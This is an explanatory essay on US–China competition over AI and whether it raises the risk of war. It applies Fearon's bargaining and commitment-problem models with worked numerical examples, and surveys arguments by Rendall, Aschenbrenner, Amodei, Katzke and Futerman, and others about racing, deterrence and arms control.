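# AI competition between states, differing rules on surveillance, and the risk of war

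## How AI competition could bear on war and peace

Governments compete over artificial intelligence (AI) because many of them expect it to determine how much economic and military power each will have in the coming decades. The United States and China lead the field, and most of the literature is about them. Both have nuclear weapons, and both have a stake in Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's most advanced chips. They also govern AI differently, especially in how the state may use it to watch its own people and how far the state directs the companies that build it. Scholars disagree about whether this competition makes war more likely, partly because people often use "the AI race" to mean different contests.

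### Who competes, and over what

Building a leading AI system takes compute, the chips and data centres on which models train and run, and a handful of countries control the means of producing it. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) traces the supply chain to the few firms and countries it depends on. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures an estimated 92 percent of the most advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML supplies almost all the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Those machines contain American components, which lets Washington press the Netherlands to refuse export licences for China. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into chips and other electronics. The United States has used its position to impose export controls, legal limits on selling technology such as advanced chips to other countries. Kahl, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, estimated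 that American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent.

Späth argues that the contest works differently for everyone else. Models that anyone can download have tended to catch up with the best ones within months, so a state can get AI good enough for most purposes without building its own leading model. It cannot be independent at every step of the supply chain, so it must choose whom to depend on and on what terms. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) likewise advises middle powers to compete at using AI in their governments and economies. But according to Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), a growing number of countries fear relying on others and are looking for alternatives to American and Chinese AI, even where the alternatives perform less well.

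Militaries already use AI in war. Späth reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines Anthropic's Claude model with software from the data company Palantir, helped American planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Ukrainian drones can lock onto a target and hit it after jamming cuts the link to their pilot.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, list some of the labels in circulation: an AI arms race, a military race, an innovation race, a race to adopt. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, sort the American–Chinese contest into five:

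- The race to innovate is the sprint for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as a capable person. Kahl and Mitre give American companies a narrow and fragile lead.
- The race to bring AI into national security consists in turning commercial models into better intelligence and better weapons. They think slow procurement holds the United States back, while Chinese policy pushes commercial technology into the armed forces.
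- The race to bring AI into the economy runs through factories, logistics, hospitals and banks. American firms excel in software, but China leads the world in installing industrial robots.
- The race to supply the rest of the world is for foreign buyers of chips, data centres, models and technical standards. China offers developing countries cheap systems that are good enough, and American investment goes mostly to rich partners.
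- The race to the bottom is one that both countries would do better to avoid, in which each cuts corners on safety to keep up with the other.

Losing foreign customers costs a country income and influence, but a country could lose its independence if a rival learned how to destroy its nuclear weapons. Only a loss of that second kind gives a government an obvious reason to use force. The United States and China also may not be pursuing the same goal. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) contrasts America's fascination with AGI and China's emphasis on steady improvement and wide adoption, especially in robotics.

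### Terms from the study of war

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. New technology can change it, but the country that invents the technology does not always benefit. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and saw it as a base for planes that spotted targets for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) presents this case as a warning to the United States.

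An arms race is a build-up in which rivals expand a military capability in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Arms races often arise from a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Missile defence created such a dilemma during the Cold War. Peace between the superpowers depended on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A missile shield protects its owner but weakens the other side's ability to retaliate, so it can look like preparation for a first strike. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences.

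Writers on AI often confuse preventive war with pre-emptive attack. A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, a motive that can build over years. The political scientist James Fearon gives the 1991 war over Kuwait as an example. In his reading, its purpose was to keep Iraq from gaining a hold over the world's oil, and nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States. A state launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack, a motive that arises in a crisis of days or hours. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, although historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking.

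### Why states fight when fighting costs them

Modern theories of war start from the puzzle of why states fight when a peaceful deal could leave both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates it with two states that must divide $100. Either can instead start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole amount. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

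In general terms, let the whole stake equal 1, let *p* be state A's chance of winning, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B. War is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so both sides prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it exists as long as war has any cost, and its position depends on the states' relative strength. If A's chance of winning rose from 50 to 80 percent, the range in the example would shift from $30–$70 to $60–$100. A stronger state can demand more, but that alone gives neither side a reason to fight. Fearon therefore rejects the common claim that a shift in the balance of power, or a security dilemma, is enough to explain a war, because one has to show what kept the two sides from a deal.

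His first answer is private information that each side has reason to misstate. Suppose that both states in the example feel sure of victory. Each then values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could in principle share what they know and correct their estimates, but a state gains by exaggerating its strength to win concessions, or by hiding it to keep a military surprise. In 1904 Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more than Russia about both armies but could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because the Russians would not have believed a boast and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already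 told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A government can make a warning believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but such steps themselves raise the risk of war.

The second answer is a commitment problem. Even if two states agree about who is stronger and understand each other's aims, a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength against a declining one, because no court or police force stands above states to enforce its promise. The declining state may then prefer to fight a preventive war now, while its chances are better. In Fearon's account, it does so because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, and it need not expect an attack. Pre-emption has the same structure. Two gunslingers might both prefer to live in peace, but if each could safely shoot the other in the back, neither can trust the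 other's promise not to. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself. He thinks it more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to resolve. He thinks preventive motives are more common and important than pre-emptive ones.

Fearon also considered disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, as an explanation for war. He found this explanation weaker, since states can usually offer money or concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006) argued that such cases are really commitment problems.

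All of this assumes leaders who reason well and bear the burdens of war, and Fearon left aside the many who do neither. A Brookings commentary, *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, puts much more weight on overconfidence. In its account, aggressors often go to war because they believe a new technology will let them win quickly. Germany trusted its railways and industry in 1914, and the United States trusted precision weapons in Iraq in 2003.

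### What "different approaches to governance" covers

Governance here covers domestic surveillance, control of AI companies, and limits on military AI. AI surveillance is the use of AI to identify, track or profile people, for example by recognising faces or searching messages and records. States differ in how freely their police and security services may use it. Kahl and Mitre warn that China may export surveillance and censorship along with the cheap AI infrastructure it sells to developing countries.

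China and the United States also differ in how they control companies, though the contrast between command and freedom is not clear-cut. The Chinese state requires civilian firms to cooperate with the military. American firms set their own limits on military work and have since loosened them, as Erskine and Miller recount. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons. In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

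Limits on military AI mostly concern which decisions a human must make. Ukraine maintains that a person confirms every drone strike. Späth does not expect this rule to last, because confirmation takes time and jamming can make it impossible. Several governments have also given assurances about human control over nuclear launches. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are not convinced that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

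### From narrow AI to AGI

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Horowitz took up the question the next year. He compared AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which make many other things possible but are not themselves weapons. He considered only narrow AI, systems that do one constrained task such as playing the board game Go, because experts disagreed about whether general AI was near or hundreds of years away.

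Horowitz thought much depended on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or a military after its invention. If private companies led development and armies could use much the same algorithms, the technology would spread fast, and the gap between the United States, China and others would narrow. If the important uses came from defence laboratories, or if computing costs priced out all but the richest, early adopters would keep their lead. In both cases armed forces would have to find the money and reorganise, which leading militaries often do badly. Katagiri, also writing about narrow AI, thought in 2023 that it was unlikely to become a major cause of war between states soon, but expected it to change the distribution of military capability and raise the chance of inadvertent conflict.

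Attention has since moved to AGI and to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary. Rendall and colleagues require it to match the most competent humans, while *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, lets each contributor choose a definition. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have quickly moved earlier. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect AGI within a decade.

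The change reached official policy in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The word "race" also came to imply higher stakes. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that for years it could refer to ordinary economic competition as easily as to a contest for world domination. By July 2026 President Trump was telling reporters, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (quoted in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, 2026). Such statements presuppose a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Power would shift slowly if armies first had to retrain and re-equip, as in Horowitz's account, but it could shift much faster if AI systems took over designing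 better AI systems.

### Four views and what divides them

Some authors think AI competition makes war more likely. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make the balance of power less clear and to raise fears that it is shifting. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's two mechanisms and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

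Others hold that democracies must lead in AI to keep authoritarian states from dominating. Hal Brands, the editor of a 2026 volume on the geopolitics of AI, writes that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage" (quoted in a review by Alnajar). Brands agrees with the first group that a lead in AI could matter enormously, but his advice is nearly the opposite of theirs.

A third view is that the risk of war is overstated. Fearon now holds this view, thirty years after stating the puzzle. In his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would give no state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or block its missiles. He worries more about small groups gaining access to weapons of mass destruction.

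A fourth group sees the danger in talk of a race and in efforts to contain China. Triolo, in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, argues that the American campaign to slow Chinese companies has held back international work on AI safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology executives promoting the story of a race to politicians. This view is compatible with the first one, since Rendall and colleagues fear a race but also think that China does not yet appear determined to pursue one.

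Much of the dispute is about how fast AI shifts power and whether a lead lasts. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. If rivals catch up that quickly or faster, the arguments for preventive war and for putting winning above all else both weaken. But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike were possible.

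The four camps also disagree about speed. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race could shorten a dangerous period of uncertainty, while Miles Brundage thinks that speed leads companies and states to cut corners. Other questions are how much surveillance adds to a state's power, whether differences in rules and values cause conflict or merely accompany it, whether a government would attack a rival's AI programme, and whether AI would make a crisis harder to contain. A final question is what rivals that govern AI so differently could agree on, and how each would know that the other was keeping its word.

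## The view that AI competition makes war more likely

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers for the United States in a race to superintelligence: China could win, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of the AI. Their argument about war uses both of Fearon's explanations. Rivals may misjudge each other's strength, and a state that expects to fall behind may fight while it still can. Miles Brundage, who used to work on AI policy at OpenAI, makes a similar argument in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, but puts more weight on how little time governments would have to react. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addresses those who want America to race, and argues that the usual reasons for racing also give a rival reasons to attack.

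### Why rivals may misjudge each other

Satellites can photograph missile silos and airfields, and analysts can estimate roughly how much compute a data centre holds. But analysts cannot tell from outside which algorithms run there or what the resulting models can do. Developers may also use their best models internally for some time before releasing them. AI therefore "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. They add that even direct tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who would win a war.

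Cyberattacks add to the problem. A state that has secretly broken into its rival's military networks has good reason to expect victory, while the rival, unaware of the breach, may be just as confident. The intruder cannot correct the rival's mistake by revealing the breach, because the rival would then repair its networks. Japan was in much the same position in 1904, when it could not explain its confidence to Russia without revealing its plan.

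Outsiders also struggle to tell commercial research from military preparation, which Brundage thinks could lead each side to assume the worst. For example, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at the game of Go, Chinese military researchers took the private company's achievement as a sign of American state power.

Good spying would reduce such errors. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that China will follow American AI development closely, because American projects probably lack the security to prevent it. But accurate information does not remove the motive for preventive war, which is strongest when both sides agree about where the balance of power is heading. A spy who reports that a rival is months from a breakthrough may settle a disagreement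 about strength and thereby give his government a reason to attack.

### Why the speed of the shift matters

Rendall and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same work faster. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The first state to go through such a period might learn to find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that fast autonomous weapons could destroy nuclear forces or their command systems.

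A simplified version of Fearon's model shows why a sudden change is hard to bargain over. A declining state and a rising state dispute a prize that yields 10 a year for ten years. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning now, so it expects 40 from war (half of 100, less 10).

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 20 percent next year, when nine years of the prize remain. War will then be worth only 8 to it (20 percent of 90, minus 10), so the rising state will have no reason to offer more than that. Today the rising state can offer at most this year's whole yield. The declining state can therefore get at most 18 from peace (10 now and 8 later), and it does better to fight at once.

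Both states would be better off if the rising state could bind itself to giving the other 41 over the ten years, because the rising state would keep 59 instead of the 40 it can expect from war. But next year the rising state would gain by breaking its promise, and nobody could stop it.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 45 percent, war next year will still be worth 30.5 to it. Peace can then give it 40.5, more than the 40 it would get by fighting now, so peace holds. The rising state can pay compensation only out of the current year's yield, so it can cover a drop of up to 10 a year in the value of fighting. That is enough for a drop from 40 to 30.5 but not for one from 40 to 8.

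A large decline in a state's chance of winning need not cause war if it comes slowly. At five points a year, a fall from 50 to 20 percent takes six years. The value of fighting drops by at most 9.5 in any of those years, so the rising state can always offer enough to keep the peace.

Much also depends on who sets the terms later. Fearon lets the rising state set them. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining state make the offers, which leaves it better off. If its chance of winning falls to 20 percent, it must give its rival the 62 that the rival could gain by fighting next year (80 percent of 90, less 10), but it keeps the other 28. Peace is then worth 38 to the declining state, which is still less than 40.

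| Chance of winning next year | Value of war now | Most that peace can give if the rising state sets later terms | Most that peace can give if the declining state sets later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 40 | 40.5 (peace) | 60.5 (peace) |
| 30% | 40 | 27 (war) | 47 (peace) |
| 20% | 40 | 18 (war) | 38 (war) |

Powell shows that, in general, bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received what it could get by fighting. He shows that the same condition explains pre-emptive attacks. If striking first is a great advantage, a state that decides to keep talking causes a large and sudden shift in power, because it gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

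The cost of war matters as much as the shift in power. If war cost each side 40 instead of 10, fighting now would be worth only 10 to the declining state. The rising state could offer that much from this year's yield alone, so no later decline, however steep, would make war the better choice. Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war far more than that. Anyone who expects a preventive war between nuclear powers has to explain either how the attacker could keep the cost down or why future peace would be worse for it than getting none of the prize.

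### Why a leader's promises would be hard to believe

Patell and Guest call the worst outcome for the weaker state "trampling", meaning that the leading state uses AI to threaten the weaker state's survival. A government that expected this might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. The leading state would like to commit in advance to not trampling its rival, but Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. First, penalties that would restrain a state today might matter little once AI had made it far richer and stronger. For example, a huge sum of money pledged as security could become trivial to the state after a period of very fast growth. Second, intentions change. A rival might trust the current president and still fear a successor, or fear that overwhelming power would change the president's own aims.

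Some Americans' public statements have made their country's intentions harder to trust. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the American dominance that followed the Cold War. Katzke and Futerman think such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

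In a parallel case before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Russia had an interest in calming them by promising restraint in the Balkans. Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", because once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy whatever Russia had promised. He thinks the fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much more willing to risk war over Serbia, but did not start the war by itself.

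Brundage argues that governments would also have less time to reach a stable balance than they had after 1945. The superpowers reached a fairly stable one only after years of work on nuclear strategy, diplomacy and contacts between their armed forces. AI could transform the situation within weeks or months. He predicted in September 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A government that saw a point of no return approaching might feel it had to strike, even on incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, though the usual term is preventive war.

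### Turning the argument for racing around

Katzke and Futerman start from two beliefs held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, China and Russia should see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence, and would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before it succeeded. An all-out attack would invite nuclear retaliation, but a rival might risk a limited one with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. In terms of the worked example, a limited attack is an attempt to lower the cost of war.

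They find only three conditions under which America could race without a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing, and America would have no need to.
- America might hide how close it was. Energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might expect to win the race themselves. This requires a close contest, which would leave no time for safety work.

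America gains little from racing if rivals can steal its research and keep up. But if tight security prevents the theft, rivals are more likely to use force, and concentrating the project in a few secure places makes it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage without arguing for it. Their reasoning is therefore most persuasive against people who already believe in such an advantage, and it gives no independent reason to expect a war. A reader who thinks AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, can accept every step and still conclude that the danger is small. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that gradual progress would let other states keep up.

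### Doubts, and a reply

Rendall and colleagues raise several objections to their own case. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, in which case they would not go to war over it. China's leaders may be especially hard to persuade. According to IAPS, influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Destroying a rival's programme might also be impossible. Since China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, it is hard to picture either attacking the other over computer research that looks harmless.

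Rendall and his co-authors reply that the United States ran such a risk in 1962, when it risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", a figure quoted in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. A government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

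The Cuban missile crisis supports only part of their argument. It shows that leaders will accept a high risk of nuclear war, but not that they will open fire on a nuclear power. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and the crisis ended in a bargain. He also had photographs of missiles, whereas a leader worried about AI would have to act on disputed estimates of what software could do. The reply does weaken the reassurance that disbelief provides, because leaders who took superintelligence seriously only once an intelligence explosion had begun would have very little time left to negotiate.

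Rendall and his co-authors also point to Taiwan, which China claims. An AI race would add to the tension there because of the island's chip factories, and make a crisis more likely to turn into war. War starting this way seems more plausible than a sudden attack on data centres, because neither side would have to choose war for the sake of AI. One of them would only have to take greater risks than usual in an existing dispute, as Germany did in 1914.

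They do not think such a race is inevitable, or even that it has clearly begun. They note that China seems uninterested and that Washington has at times loosened its export controls in ways that do not fit a determined race. They fear that American talk of a race could persuade China to join in. In September 2026 President Trump was still declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### What would have to be true

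The case for preventive war depends above all on how much, and how quickly, a lead in AI would change a state's chance of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would bring domination. A state might have to be many steps ahead of its rivals, who could steal its models, copy them or sabotage its work. If they are right, the shift would be closer to the fall to 45 percent in the example than to the fall to 20, and the states could still reach a bargain. To gain an advantage decisive enough to make rivals desperate, a state would also need a way to overcome nuclear retaliation, since a rival that can still destroy its enemy's cities keeps much of its bargaining power.

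Other premises concern the state that is falling behind. Its leaders must see the shift coming while they can still act, and they must believe that an attack would delay the rival's programme by enough to be worth the consequences. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out variables for judging when AGI might tempt a state into preventive war. The leaders must also have no promise from the rival that they can rely on. Patell and Guest think this condition may be weaker than it looks, because a state may need only modest reassurance to hold back if it is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether America is close to one or whether America would abuse it.

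War through misjudgement could happen without superintelligence or a decisive advantage, as long as governments think that AI matters in battle and cannot tell how good the other side's AI is.

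## The view that democracies must lead to keep authoritarian states from dominating

Some people who think superintelligence could let one state disarm another conclude that the United States should build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects China to make an all-out effort to build AGI once its leaders grasp what it would mean. If he is right, holding back would not let the United States prevent a race, and might leave the decisive advantage to a dictatorship.

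The case combines three claims: that AI makes dictatorship worse for the people who live under it, that a dictatorship with the best AI would endanger other countries, and that a clear democratic lead makes war less likely. Advocates often treat these as a single claim, but someone who is sure of the first two may still think that racing dictatorships for the lead in AI is a likely way to start a war.

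### What the advocates propose

Dario Amodei set out an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei hopes that the adversaries would eventually prefer those benefits to competing with a stronger opponent.

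His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes the terms of membership. Members would share chips, defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met these standards, and ideally every country would.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put its proposed AGI programme first among the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve members approved. The commissioners asked for multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, which would give orders for AI equipment priority over most others. They defined AGI more strictly than most, as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which many authors would call superintelligence. Both measures would speed up the programme without reassuring China. In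 November 2026 the Commission's leaders warned that China could use American chips and AI to strengthen its armed forces.

The Trump administration also wants America to win, but more for economic reasons. This disappoints Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, that China's political aims are the real problem. They complain that the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, mentions China only twice. The November 2025 National Security Strategy stresses economic competition, and the 2026 National Defense Strategy even expresses hope for "a decent peace" on terms that China could accept, a hope they consider unfounded.

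### What AI could do for a dictator at home

Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen. AI that read all electronic messages could list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. Aschenbrenner argues that a dictatorship could become permanent if soldiers and police officers, who can overthrow a ruler, were replaced by robots built to obey one person.

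Permanent repression would require AI that reliably obeys its owner, and Aschenbrenner himself expects superhuman systems to be hard to control. A ruler would also depend on the engineers who maintain the systems, at least until AI could do their work. Repression could still become much easier without becoming permanent, which would seriously harm the people subjected to it.

But this alone does not give democracies a reason to seek a lead, since a government can watch its own people without the world's best AI. Amodei acknowledges that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own population, as the rival blocs do in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

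A democratic lead would help Chinese citizens only if the democracies used it to put pressure on the Chinese government, which Amodei wants them to do. He says a dominant coalition could "contain" autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, and he wants democratic intelligence services to weaken such governments from within. He also raises the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader who read this could reasonably conclude that an American lead would threaten the Communist Party's rule, even without an invasion. Using the lead to do more for Chinese citizens would therefore give their government more reason to fear it.

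The contrast between democracies and authoritarian states also depends on democracies staying democratic. Amodei ranks democracies second, after China, among the actors who might use AI to seize power, because a handful of officials could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He would ban governments from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and would allow autonomous weapons only under close oversight.

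### What a dictatorship with the best AI could do to others

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but an American-led coalition of roughly the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He reasons that if superintelligence squeezed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and in a fast intelligence explosion a few months might be enough.

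Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the example leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome it. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot-run factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Amodei is less certain. He says that nuclear deterrence may well hold, but that the stakes are too high to rely on it. He also suggests that a country could take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, without doing anything clear-cut enough to make a nuclear response seem appropriate.

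All of this would be as true of an American lead as of a Chinese one. Anyone who argues that a dictatorship's lead is more dangerous has to show that a dictatorship is more likely to abuse it. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend and that they might leave other countries alone, but he cites their treatment of the Uyghurs and Hong Kong, and their threats against Taiwan, as reasons not to take the chance. The Commission argues more specifically that Xi Jinping has concentrated so much authority in himself that probably nobody could talk him out of a decision that risked a catastrophic war. This is a good reason to fear a Chinese miscalculation over Taiwan, with or without advanced AI, but weaker evidence that China would try to dominate the world if it could.

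Keeping China behind in the largest models would also not necessarily keep it behind in power. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from one of the Commission's own research groups, warns that China could use data from its factories to build an advantage even if controls on training chips succeeded.

### Whether a lead would buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years over China, so that it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its systems, or spend much of its compute on safety research. He thinks that with a lead of two months, fear of China would keep it from slowing down. Both countries would be inventing new weapons so fast that neither could rely on deterrence from one month to the next.

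This argument works only if America keeps its lead and is willing to give up some of it. Aschenbrenner doubted the first condition in 2024, because he thought Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms from American companies and China could build power stations for data centres faster than America could. The second condition looks just as doubtful. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Dodge and Hochberg want America to go "as quickly as possible" to keep its military edge. A government that followed their advice would never find a good moment to stop, because every pause would shrink the lead it was trying to keep.

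### Why not agree on limits?

Aschenbrenner expects any early treaty on superintelligence to collapse. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could have gained much by secretly building more. But if a few months' progress in AI could be decisive, a country that cheated might win outright, and each side would suspect the other of cheating.

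Dodge and Hochberg think China in particular would cheat on an AI treaty. American courts and agencies would enforce it against American companies, they argue, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind in the best models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. Inspectors would have little to count, because one model might help a lawyer, a fraudster and a biologist on the same day without any measurable change. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of their paper that contains this argument.) They propose that America and its allies instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise.

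Dodge and Hochberg's historical evidence supports their argument less than they suggest. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but as they acknowledge, the other powers knew about those violations and lacked the will to respond. The case shows that a treaty needs enforcement, but it offers little evidence about whether anyone could detect cheating on an AI agreement. China's weaker position is also ambiguous evidence, because a country that expects to lose a race has an honest reason to want limits as well as a dishonest one.

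If Dodge and Hochberg are right that nobody can verify promises about AI, then China cannot verify America's promises either. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes America can win the AI race and then reassure China.

### What the loser is supposed to accept

Aschenbrenner hopes America can offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He models this on the Cold War nuclear bargain, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear power in return for agreeing not to build nuclear weapons. Amodei likens his own offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953. Dodge and Hochberg cite the same programme as a warning, because some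 of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

The main objection to the whole strategy, which Katzke and Futerman raised, is that a rival would fight to stop an open bid for dominance. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark says the strategy is against America's own security interests. *Against Aschenbrenner* also argues that presenting AI as a struggle for national survival helps to bring that struggle about.

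Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, because each side would want to disable the other's data centres before falling permanently behind. He also notes that forecasts put both AGI and China's readiness to invade Taiwan at about 2027. He wants to make the offer partly to head off a last attempt at sabotage, but he would wait until America's victory was clear, and a rival's motive to attack is strongest then or shortly before.

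The benefits would also come too late. The declining state in the worked example needed its compensation early because it could not trust later payments. Amodei's coalition would instead withhold chips from China now and offer medicines, growth and security later, in return for China's giving up the contest. China would have to trust the coalition to deliver those benefits.

An advocate can answer that China might have no good way to attack, or might fear nuclear war more than American dominance. Either could keep the peace, but the peace would then depend on fear of war, and the offer to share benefits would add little.

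### How America could make its restraint believable

Patell and Guest ask how America could convince a rival that it would not abuse overwhelming power. They find that an expensive show of good faith does not work. Suppose dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. An aggressive government would also spend 60 now on proving its good intentions to avoid an attack in the meantime, since it could still gain 100 later, so China learns nothing from the spending.

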